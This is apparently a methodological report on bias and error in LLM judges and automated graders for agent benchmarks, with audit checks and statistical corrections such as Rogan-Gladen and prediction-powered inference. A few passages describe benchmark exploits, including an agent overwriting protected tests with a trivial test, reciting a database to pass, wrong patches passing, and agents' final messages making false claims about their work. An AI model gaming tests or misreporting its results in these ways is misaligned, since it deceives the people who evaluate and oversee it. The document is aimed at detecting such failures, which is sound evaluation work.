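Li told the judges in the prompt that a conversation succeeds only if the agent followed the policy, which includes the rule about mixed turns. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol's objection was correct and the database check was too lenient. If the standard were applied literally, every conversation Claude had would fail and GPT-4o's retail success rate would be at most about 35%, which would make GPT-4o the better agent.

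GPT-6 Sol accepted 41 of Claude's successful conversations, so it didn't apply the rule literally. Its scores therefore measure neither how many requests the agents completed nor how often they obeyed the policy.

Whoever deploys the agent has to decide whether the rule matters. A customer who receives the right refund probably won't care that the agent sent a message and made a tool call in the same turn, but the company's software might not be able to handle both at once. Other breaches are clearly serious. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. A database check can't detect these breaches, but a judge given the policy might. Scoring task success and policy compliance separately, as Im's annotators did, would show whether an agent had failed the customer or broken a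 rule.

### Errors that followed the experts' ranking

Differential error did less harm on web tasks. Li reanalysed 1,106 of the runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, using verdicts from 14 judges and the benchmarks' own rules. Compared with other agents' failures on the same tasks, all 15 graders accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four agents, more often (by 5.0 points on average) and failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often (by 6.7 points on average). Four agents are too few to establish a link with capability, but the direction is the same as on SWE-bench.

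These errors widened the gaps between strong and weak agents, which the graders' other errors had narrowed. The graders' decisions differed from the experts' in 29 of 90 comparisons, while those of a simulated judge without differential error differed in about half. In 27 of the 29, the grader missed a difference that the experts' labels had established, and in the other two it found one they didn't support. A team relying on these graders would often have missed that one agent was better, but no grader reversed a significant result, so the team wouldn't have confidently chosen the worse agent.

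The same data give mixed evidence that judges prefer their own model family. Li made 14 comparisons, and three stood out:

- A Claude 3.7 judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents'. The average for all 15 graders was 5.0 points, so little of this can be family preference.
- A Qwen2.5-VL judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes.
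- A Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, and every other grader was also harsher on them.

On τ-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Claude and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, favoured Claude.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured a judge's accuracy separately for each of six web agents. The researchers ran the agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people label each run. Their judge, WebJudge, lists what the task requires, selects the relevant screenshots, and gives a verdict based on those screenshots and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's final message because the researchers found that such messages often contain false claims.

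WebJudge's agreement with people ranged from 79.1% to 86.7% across the six agents when it used GPT-4o, and from 82.3% to 89.3% when it used o4-mini. Its success rates were off by an average of 3.8 points, and its ranking stayed close to the human one. That is accurate enough to rank agents whose success rates are far apart. But if the judge overstated one agent's rate by 3.8 points and understated another's by the same amount, it could erase a seven-point lead. Agreement rates alone can't rule this out, because they don't show whether the judge overstated or understated each agent's success rate.

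### Different labels, different winners

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, used the full set of web runs from Lù and colleagues to find which agent came first under each source of labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o came first under those of a GPT-4o mini judge. The judge overstated the overall success rate by 7.9 points, and the benchmarks' rules understated it by 8.6. The judge and the rules each reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

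Even a very good judge could have changed the winner here, because the experts' labels put Claude only about one percentage point ahead of GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in 33.9% of its runs and GPT-4o in 32.8%.

Bodhwani and colleagues found the same weakness when customer-service agents had similar success rates. They compared 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench, assuming that a team would release whichever agent received the higher average score from their Claude Opus 4.8 judge. When two agents' success rates under the benchmark's own grading differed by 10 points or more, the judge gave the higher average score to the less successful agent in under 1% of pairs. This rose to 31% of pairs when the difference was under 10 points, and to 45%, close to chance, when it was within five points. The 31% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 11.6% to 50.0%, because the 25 configurations share a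 small number of underlying models.

The judge and the benchmark graded the same conversations, so the 31% measures how often they disagreed about which agent had done better, not how often a team would release a worse agent. The strongest agents' success rates have standard errors of about three points, so two agents with similar rates could easily switch rank in new conversations.

Some of these disagreements are hard to explain by a judge's preference for its own model family. One configuration of GPT-5.4 succeeded on 74% of its tasks and one of Claude Opus 4.6 on 87%, yet Opus 4.8, acting as judge, ranked the GPT-5.4 configuration third of the 25 and the Opus 4.6 configuration fourth. Opus 4.8 generally favours Claude agents, so that preference can't be why it ranked GPT-5.4 higher.

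Customer satisfaction would be an even worse basis for choosing. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. They were satisfied with 40, and the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so their satisfaction did not help predict success. A model that rated satisfaction from the dialogue alone gave one Qwen3-32B configuration 5.60 out of 7 and the same GPT-5.4 configuration 5.57, although Qwen had succeeded on only 37% of its tasks. Such ratings may accurately measure the customer's experience, but they don't measure whether the agent solved the problem.

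### Gaps too small for the number of tasks

Even a perfect grader couldn't settle some of these close comparisons. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examines the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where every agent is graded by the same tests rather than by a judge. The top two agents each solve 396 of the 500 issues. The top ten all solve the same 285 issues and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 can separate any of them.

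None of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top 30 differed significantly. In a typical pair, the two agents had different outcomes on 61 issues, but one solved only one more issue than the other. At that rate of disagreement, detecting a gap of one issue in 500 with 80% power would take about 240,000 tasks. The method does detect larger differences. On SWE-bench's full test set, which has 2,294 issues and a much wider spread of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

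Huang reached a similar result after giving each software project equal weight. Only 6 of the 45 pairs among the top ten agents differed clearly, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Small benchmarks can hide much larger gaps, since only the tasks on which two agents have different outcomes help to separate them. If two agents are equally good, each such task is as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that all n of them favour the same agent is

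2 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. Significance at the usual 5% level therefore takes a lead of at least six tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate that this is 2.0 percentage points on a benchmark of 307 tasks and 12.5 points on one of 48. Usually some tasks favour the weaker agent, and the lead then has to be larger still. On 48 SWE-bench tasks, an agent that cost $170.78 to run beat one that cost $34.16 by 14.6 points, or seven tasks, and the difference wasn't significant.

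More tasks would eventually show whether such a gap is real. But if the GPT-5 mini judge made the same errors on new issues, adding tasks would not correct the 8-point gain it measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

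## Checks that detect grader bias

Some grader errors show up within an hour of testing, and others only after experts have labelled hundreds of runs. The quick checks should come first, because there is little point in paying experts to audit a grader that marks the correct answers in its own answer key as wrong.

### Work with a known outcome

The cheapest check is to run the grader on outputs whose correct grade is already known. For example, a benchmark's reference solutions should pass. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) applied this check to Datacurve's benchmark within days of the benchmark's release. Grading all 113 reference solutions took less than an hour on one rented machine and cost less than a dollar, because no language model was involved.

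At first, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim traced the failures to the audit's own setup, which lacked a program needed to start the test environments. After the repair, 109 solutions passed and four still failed, even when Kim ran them one at a time. The tasks may be broken, the tests may give random results, or the environments may have changed since the release. Whatever the reason, an agent that wrote exactly the reference solution to one of these four tasks would have failed. Datacurve's own audit, which put false rejections at 1.1% according to VentureBeat, covered 30 DeepSWE tasks. A random sample of that size would miss all four about 29% of the time.

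A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct ones. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four automatic graders of maths answers by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning. Any rejection must then be an error, so nobody has to review it. The same method works for code. For example, renaming `get_annotation` throughout the original pylint fix would leave the diagrams unchanged but make the tests fail, which would expose the tests' hidden requirement for that name.

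Another check is to give the grader work that should fail. The simplest example is an agent that does nothing, and Zhu and colleagues describe several more. An agent that recites the whole τ-bench database to the customer passes the 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks whose answer key is a piece of database text. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. Replacing them with a test that 1 equals 1 earned a perfect score.

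Wrong solutions that look plausible are a harder test. DeepSWE did much worse on this test. In *Veritas*, about a third of the tasks passed a reference solution with a block of changes missing. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found known-wrong patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Judges need this check too, because a test set of only good work can make a lenient judge look excellent. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* that 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but were too ready to agree with invalid feedback.

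Zhu and colleagues include such tests in a wider checklist, which covers whether tasks are solvable without shortcuts, whether a pass indicates success, and whether the published report discloses the remaining faults. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also recommend looking for odd results in trial runs. If agents fail seemingly easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

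The researchers used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, so it passed agents whose command had never run. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

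Known answers need retesting as the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web-browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. Running the reference solutions every month would reveal tasks that have broken in this way.

Some developers now publish their own answers to the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) says that a separate agent scores results on hidden test data and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Readers can learn from such answers which safeguards exist, but not how often the grader errs on real runs or whether it errs more for one agent than another.

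### Counts and version records

The next checks use records that the evaluation software already keeps. Liu recommends reporting the graded fraction, marking who wrote each recorded action, keeping the grader's version fixed, and publishing the verdicts that change after regrading.

Developers should calculate the graded fraction separately for each agent, because a single average for HAL would have hidden the gap between its two agents. They should also break down unreadable verdicts by agent and state a rule for counting them. Li requested each unreadable verdict again, counted those still unreadable as rejections, and repeated the analysis without them.

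Missing verdicts can also cluster on particular tasks. In Li's SWE-bench study, Gemini's first 15 failed requests came from only nine issues. Li recovered eight of the verdicts and later repeated the analysis without the nine issues. The number of comparisons with detectable differential error fell from 32 to 27 of 60, so the missing verdicts did not explain the main result.

These checks find lost, misread and outdated verdicts. They can't find a verdict that arrived safely and is wrong.

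### The same run with one thing changed

To test whether an irrelevant cue affects a judge, testers change the cue, keep the agent's work the same and compare the verdicts. They can swap the order of two answers, remove the agent's name, lengthen its messages or add a false remark about its work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing how reliable a judge is.

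Judges sometimes change their verdicts when given the same input again, so a test for bias needs a baseline. Suppose a judge assesses 200 runs twice with the same prompt and changes 20 verdicts, ten in each direction. When the testers add a false remark that an expert approved the run, 24 verdicts change, 20 from rejection to acceptance and four the other way. The number of changes has barely risen, but the judge now accepts 8 percentage points more runs. If the remark had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

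Google's October 2026 guidance also starts with repeated scoring. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends measuring how much a judge's scores vary for the same output and treating large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. The five judges that Soumik tested had a position bias of at most 0.04, but four of them strongly preferred formatted text. A team that tested only answer order would have missed this larger formatting bias.

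Some cues are hard to isolate in an agent's run. Even with the model's name removed, its writing style may still identify it, and shortening a run may delete evidence that the judge needs. Adding a harmless step, such as reopening a page the agent has already read, is a safer way to test the effect of length.

A cue distorts a comparison between two agents when it appears more often in one agent's runs than in the other's. Suppose a closing phrase makes a judge 8 percentage points more likely to accept a failed run. If the phrase appears in 10% of the old version's failures and 60% of the new version's, it raises the new version's false-positive rate by 4 points more than the old version's. If it is equally common in both, it doesn't change the difference between the rates.

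Perturbation tests measure a judge's sensitivity to the cues that somebody thought to test, and they provide little evidence of its accuracy. A judge that accepted every run would pass every perturbation test because its verdict would never change.

### Two graders that work differently

Comparing graders takes more work, because someone has to read the runs they disagree on. It works best when the graders have different weaknesses, such as a database check and a judge given the company's policy. On τ-bench, Li found the dispute over mixed messages and tool calls by reading the reasons GPT-6 Sol gave for rejecting conversations that the database check had passed.

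Google's guidance recommends grading the same output with at least two models and checking whether they disagree. In Li's customer-service study, the four judges split evenly on 31% of Claude's conversations and 23% of GPT-4o's. A gap like this suggests that one agent is harder to grade, and reviewers can use it to decide where to start reading.

Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence that they are right. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) advises giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, so that a panel doesn't count one opinion several times. But judges may also correlate because they are all accurate, and their verdicts alone don't show whether they are accurate or share a bias. Li's three SWE-bench judges were all more lenient towards failures by better agents. Comparing their verdicts with the test results revealed this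 bias, which their agreement would have hidden.

Reviewers should also read some runs on which the graders agree. When GPT-5.5 re-examined Li's patches, it disputed about 3% of the verdicts on which the tests and all the judges agreed. If two graders agree on 900 of 1,000 runs and 3% of those verdicts are wrong, a reviewer who reads only the disagreements will miss 27 errors.

### An audit against human labels

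An audit measures how often the grader is wrong. Reviewers should not know which agent produced a run or what the grader decided, because either could influence them. They also need the evidence and a written definition of success, or they will apply different standards, as Li's judge and the database check did.

Reviewers make mistakes too, as the disagreements between the web experts suggest. Including some work with a known outcome in the sample gives an estimate of the reviewers' error rates. Having two people label part of the sample shows how consistently they apply the definition.

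The sample should include accepted and rejected runs from every agent. A reviewer who reads only accepted runs will miss false rejections, and can estimate the grader's precision but not its false-positive rate. Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs is convenient, but calculating the grader's error rates then requires weighting each group by the number of runs it represents.

The grader from the 200-run example accepted 115 runs and rejected 85. Suppose reviewers label 40 from each group, and find 10 failures among the accepted runs and 33 among the rejected ones. Dividing 10 by 43 gives a false-positive rate of 23%, which is too low. Each accepted run in the sample stands for 115 ÷ 40 = 2.875 runs and each rejected run for 85 ÷ 40 = 2.125, so the correct estimate is

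FPR = (10 × 2.875) ÷ (10 × 2.875 + 33 × 2.125) = 29%

The true rate in that example was 30%. The same weights give a true-positive rate of 85%, compared with 81% without them.

Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty about differences between agents. Suppose a simple random sample contains 40 failed runs from each of two versions, and the judge accepted 10 of the old version's and 18 of the new version's. The estimated false-positive rates are 25% and 45%. The standard error of the 20-point gap is

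√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) = 0.104, or 10.4 points

The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 40.4 points, so it just includes zero. The audit establishes neither that the rates differ nor that they are equal. If both versions fail half their runs, a true gap of 20 points would add 10 points to the new version's score. With 80 failed runs per version and the same rates, the interval would be 5.5 to 34.5 points.

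Smaller gaps need far more labels. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% with 80% power takes about 330 failed runs per version. Strong agents require more labelling because their failures are rarer and runs must be labelled to find them. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a random sample needs about 200 runs to yield 40 failures.

### Tests for differential error

The comparison above treats the two sets of failures as unrelated. If both versions attempted the same tasks, some of the gap may come from differences in which tasks they failed, because some failures are harder to spot than others. Applying McNemar's test to only the tasks that both versions failed avoids this. The test excludes tasks on which the judge gave both runs the same verdict and measures whether the remaining verdicts favour one version.

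For example, suppose both versions fail 60 tasks, with these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts new version's run | Judge rejects new version's run |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts old version's run | 15 | 5 |
| Judge rejects old version's run | 15 | 25 |

The judge accepted 20 of the old version's failures and 30 of the new version's. Its verdicts on the two versions differed on 20 tasks, and it favoured the new version on 15 of those. If it were equally lenient towards both, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur 4.1% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would have given an interval for the difference in acceptance rates from −0.7 to 34.1 points, which includes zero.

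Running the same test on tasks that both versions solved compares the grader's true-positive rates for the two versions. On the web runs, Li compared pairs of agents under the same grader and found that the false-acceptance rates differed in 26.7% of comparisons.

McNemar's test on shared failures leaves out the tasks that only one version failed, although those tasks decide which version is better. Li found that the web graders accepted 21.8% of failures on tasks that only one agent failed, compared with 13.0% on tasks that both agents failed. A grader can therefore show no bias on the shared failures and still make the comparison unfair.

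A permutation test can check many agents at once. Suppose five agents fail the same task and the judge accepts two of the five runs. If the judge treats the agents alike, every pair of runs was equally likely to be the accepted pair. The test shuffles the agents' names among these five verdicts and does the same within every other group of runs that share a task and a reference label. It then recalculates how much acceptance varies between agents. Thousands of shuffles show how often chance produces as much variation as the real data.

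Shuffling verdicts within each task and label prevents the agents' success rates and the difficulty of their tasks from causing false alarms. Li shuffled the SWE-bench verdicts 9,999 times for each of the three judges, and no shuffle produced as much variation as the real verdicts. On the web tasks, the test detected differential error in only five of 14 judges after Li corrected for multiple tests.

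Li's original measure combined each agent's successes and failures, so too many false acceptances could cancel out too many false rejections. Li therefore added a version that counts them separately. The test also has to group an agent's repeated attempts at the same task, as on τ-bench, because those attempts tend to resemble each other and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

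The test shows whether error depends on the agent, but the per-agent rates are still needed to show which agent benefits and by how much. The test can't detect an error that affects every agent equally, and a task on which only one agent has a given label provides no information.

### A statistical model of graders

A regression model can examine several possible biases together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present such a model from the UK's AI Security Institute. It predicts each score from the grader, the agent and other features, such as length. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a simple version would be

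log-odds of acceptance = baseline + grader effect + agent effect + (grader × agent) effect

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of acceptance and the chance of rejection. The grader effect shows whether a judge is stricter than the human graders overall. The last term, the interaction, shows whether the gap between judge and humans depends on the agent, as it would if the judge favoured its own model. Adding terms for individual tasks shows whether graders disagree more on some tasks than on others.

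The model helps distinguish consistent bias from random disagreement and gives an interval for each effect. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data, so their examples show how the method works but do not measure how biased real judges are.

An interaction can appear even when a judge's error rates are the same for every agent. The grader in the 200-run example has a constant TPR and FPR, but it scores weak agents too high and very strong ones too low, so the gap between judge and humans depends on the agent. To test for differential error, an analyst can fit the model separately to failed runs and to successful runs, and check whether the agent affects acceptance in either group.

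Dubois and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter, and mention a common choice of about 0.18 in log-odds in either direction. An effect of that size would raise an acceptance rate from 50% to 54.5%. Many successive agent versions differ by less than that, so teams comparing close versions need a narrower range.

### Choosing between judges

Once a team has labels, it can use them to choose a judge. Collot and colleagues, who favour J for this, suggest reporting it as balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of failures correctly rejected:

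balanced accuracy = (J + 1) ÷ 2

In one example, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 replies, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other replies. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most replies were harmless. But Judge A had a J of 0.61 and Judge B had 0.49, so a true 10-point difference between two models would appear as 6.1 points with Judge A and 4.9 with Judge B.

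Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Each simulated judge had the same error rates for every model, so the result doesn't show that balanced accuracy guards against judges whose error rates differ between models. High balanced accuracy is a good reason to shortlist a judge, but the final choice should also depend on the judge's error rates for each agent.

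Google's guidance recommends agreement measures that correct for chance, such as kappa. These help detect a lenient judge that looks accurate because most of the test items are valid. If 90 of 100 runs succeeded, a judge that accepted all 100 would agree with the labels 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Youden's J would also be zero, and unlike kappa, it doesn't depend on the share of successes.

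### Why past results don't certify a judge

A judge may agree with human reviewers, give the same verdicts when rerun and do well on labelled examples, yet still misjudge a new agent. Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed in 50 of 100 runs, and the judge agrees with the reviewers on 90% of each version's runs. All ten errors on the old version are false rejections, and all ten on the new version are false acceptances. The old version then scores 40% and the new one 60%, an apparent 20-point improvement even though both versions succeed equally often.

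Repeatability offers no protection either, as Im's consistent but lenient judge showed.

Many teams regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled runs, which can reveal that a provider has changed the model behind the judge or that someone has altered the prompt. Li regraded 100 old patches while testing the OpenHands agents, and the three judges repeated 86% to 91% of their original verdicts. Ordinary variation between repeats could explain most of the changes, so their cause is unclear.

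A judge's score on a fixed labelled set stays the same even if a new agent's failures are more convincing than any in the set. This gap can be large, because each judge's false-positive rate varied widely across the SWE-bench agents. Collot and colleagues recommend including outputs from several models, which makes the set more representative, but it still can't cover an agent that didn't exist when the team built it.

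Li therefore advises keeping the old examples to monitor the judge, labelling a fresh sample of runs for each release, and publishing each version's error rates beside its score.

The table lists the checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it requires | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Reference solutions, rewritten correct ones, and empty or broken work | Broken tasks, unfair rules, easy loopholes | How often the grader errs on real runs |
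| Counts and version records | Existing logs | Lost or misread verdicts, changed graders | Wrong verdicts that arrived normally |
| Perturbations | Repeated judge calls | Sensitivity to the cues tested | Other cues, and general leniency |
| Fixed labelled set | Labels collected once | Changes in the judge | New kinds of failure |
| Two unlike graders | A second grader and some reading | Conflicting standards, one-sided errors | Errors that both graders make |
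| Audit of each agent | Blind reviewers and many new labels | TPR and FPR for each agent | Small gaps, and the reviewers' own errors |

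## Correcting scores with a labelled sample

The labels from an audit can also correct the score itself. The simplest method reverses the formula that links an agent's true success rate to its reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ J

For the grader in the 200-run example, this gives (57.5 − 30) ÷ 0.55 = 50%, which is the agent's true success rate.

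The method assumes that the labels are correct and the grader does better than chance (J is above zero). It also assumes that the grader has the same TPR and FPR on the labelled runs as on the runs whose score needs correcting. The share of successes can differ between the two sets.

### How precise the correction is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to judges and add a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the standard error is

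√(A + B + C) ÷ J

- A = reported rate × (1 − reported rate) ÷ judged runs
- B = (1 − true rate)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ labelled failures
- C = (true rate)² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ labelled successes

Suppose a team estimates the error rates of the grader above from 100 failures and 100 successes, then uses them to correct the score of 200 other runs. The standard error is 8.3 points, so the 95% interval is about 34% to 66%. Grading an unlimited number of runs would remove the sampling error from the graded runs and lower the standard error to 5.3 points. If reviewers had instead labelled 200 of the agent's runs and ignored the grader, the standard error would have been 3.5 points.

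The correction therefore helps only when the judge is accurate. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the labels alone, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

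They also estimate that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide. Their example is favourable because the judge, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, accepts 30% of runs. The corrected success rate is therefore zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge accepted 50% of runs, the formula would require about 880 labels. Very small samples may not help at all. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling a judge's scores gave no reliable improvement with fewer than about 40 human-rated items.

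*Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds a grader's estimated error rates into a hypothesis test that keeps its own stated error rate even when the labelled sample is small.

### Error rates borrowed from the old version

It is expensive to label runs for every release, so a team may measure the judge's error rates only once, on the old version. Reusing those rates for the new version can make a comparison between the two worse.

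In the earlier example where the judge's FPR rose from 0.30 to 0.40, a true gain of 4 points appeared as 6.8. If the team corrects the new version's reported 64.3% with the old FPR, it gets (64.3 − 30) ÷ 0.55 = 62.4%, although the true rate is 54%. The old version's corrected rate is 50%, so the corrected gain is 12.4 points.

The size of the error follows from the formula for the reported difference. The new version's reported rate is FPR(old) + J(old) × p(new) + δ, where δ is the part of the score that comes from the change in error rates. Subtracting FPR(old) and dividing by J(old) leaves

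corrected rate = p(new) + δ ÷ J(old)

Here δ is 4.6 points, and 4.6 ÷ 0.55 = 8.4. The correction undoes the shrinkage of the true gain but also enlarges the differential error.

Borrowed rates can still help when two versions are far apart in true score and the judge's error rates are nearly the same for both. With a true gain of 20 points and a δ of 1 point, the uncorrected gain would be 8 points too small and the corrected gain 1.8 points too large. Successive versions of an agent usually differ by much less than 20 points.

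Li tested borrowed rates on all three datasets. The table gives the average error in the measured difference between two agents, in percentage points. The uncorrected τ-bench figures are calculated from the ratios that Li reports.

| Data | Uncorrected | Corrected with the other agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench version pairs | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| Web tasks | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| τ-bench airline | about 7 | 28 |
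| τ-bench retail | about 11 | 46 |

On SWE-bench, the correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median J on these pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by J multiplied δ by roughly 2.6 to 5.3. In 35% of cases, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%.

Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. When Li simulated a judge with no agent-specific error, using borrowed rates still multiplied the average error by 1.7. For the real judges the factor was 5.2, so sampling error explains only part of the increase. The increase also varied between judges, and on the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 assessed before its outage, the average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

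Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem outside agent tasks. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

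Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing the correction, but a small one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the two models were almost equal. J can also stay the same while both error rates change. If a judge becomes 10 points more likely to accept both successes and failures, J doesn't change but the score rises by 10 points.

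### Trying to make calibration carry over

A more careful method would model why the judge treats agents differently. ANCHOR, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, does this for side-by-side comparisons of chatbots. It estimates how people would score a new model that only judges have compared with older ones. For each judge,

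log-odds of preferring the new model = sensitivity × (new model's human score − old model's human score) + bias from features

The features are properties of the two answers, such as length and formatting. ANCHOR estimates each judge's sensitivity and biases from older models that both people and judges have compared. It then finds the human score that best explains the judges' verdicts on the new model.

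In a test that treated each of 20 Chatbot Arena models in turn as the new one, ANCHOR's typical error was 0.182 on the scale of human scores, compared with 0.287 for the next best method. Its ranks differed from the human ranks by an average of 0.55 places. But its 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. Part of this shortfall may be because the human scores are themselves estimates.

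ANCHOR can still work when a new model writes longer answers than the old ones, but not when the new model triggers a bias that the features leave out, as agents can easily do. To predict GPT-6 Sol's rejections of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench, the features would have to include whether an agent mixes messages with tool calls, and data from earlier agents would have to show how this affects the judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues did not test ANCHOR on agent tasks.

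### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge is off, on average, on a random sample of the runs under evaluation. It does not use the judge's error rates.

Suppose the judge accepts 57.5% of all runs. Reviewers label a random sample of the runs and pass 52% of it, while the judge accepts 60% of the same sample. The judge's rate on the sample is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all runs is 57.5 − 8 = 49.5%. This method needs no assumption about why the judge errs. For example, the 8-point gap includes any leniency specific to this version of the agent.

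The sample must come from the current runs. Lee and colleagues note that an old sample can bias PPI even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. With the grader above, the gap is −7.5 points for an agent that succeeds on 50% of runs and −18.75 points for one that succeeds on 25%. A team that used the weaker agent's gap to correct the stronger one's score would get 38.75% instead of 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer because it allows the success rate to differ. But with fresh labels for every version, PPI is the better choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that its variance is always smaller in large samples.

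A poor judge can still make PPI less precise than the labels alone, because the gap varies a lot from run to run. The tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

estimate = reviewers' average + weight × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on the labelled runs)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight is the covariance between verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the verdicts, reduced slightly if the labelled sample is large. For this grader it is about 0.56, so the estimate is 52 + 0.56 × (57.5 − 60) = 50.6%.

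To compare two versions, reviewers label both versions' runs on the same randomly chosen tasks. The calculation then uses the differences between the versions instead of their success rates. Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 6.8 points over all tasks. On 100 audited tasks, the judge's scores show a gain of 7 points and the reviewers' labels show a gain of 4, so the average gap (reviewers minus judge) is −3.0. The corrected gain is 6.8 − 3.0 = 3.8 points, close to the true gain of 4.0.

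The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. In Li's simulated audits of 80 SWE-bench tasks, the untuned intervals averaged 19.8 points wide. An interval of that width around 3.8 would run from about −6 to 14, which is too wide to show that the new version is better.

PPI++ doesn't adequately correct a very poor judge's scores either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points when the true lead was 4.8. With twice as many labels, the intervals still lay entirely above the true lead. PPI++ is roughly unbiased over many random samples, so an unlucky choice of labelled questions may explain this.

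### How many labels a judge saves

PPI++ gives narrower intervals than the labels alone, but often not by much. With 80 labelled SWE-bench tasks, Li found that the average interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++. Untuned PPI gave a wider interval, 19.8 points, than using no judge at all. The judges helped more on web tasks, where PPI++ narrowed the interval from 15.8 to 13.8 points. On τ-bench's retail tasks, with 40 labelled, PPI++ narrowed it from 17.3 to 16.7 points.

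The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. With a large supply of judged runs, each label is worth

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. For the grader in the 200-run example, ρ² is 0.31 and the factor is 1.45, so 100 labels are as good as 145.

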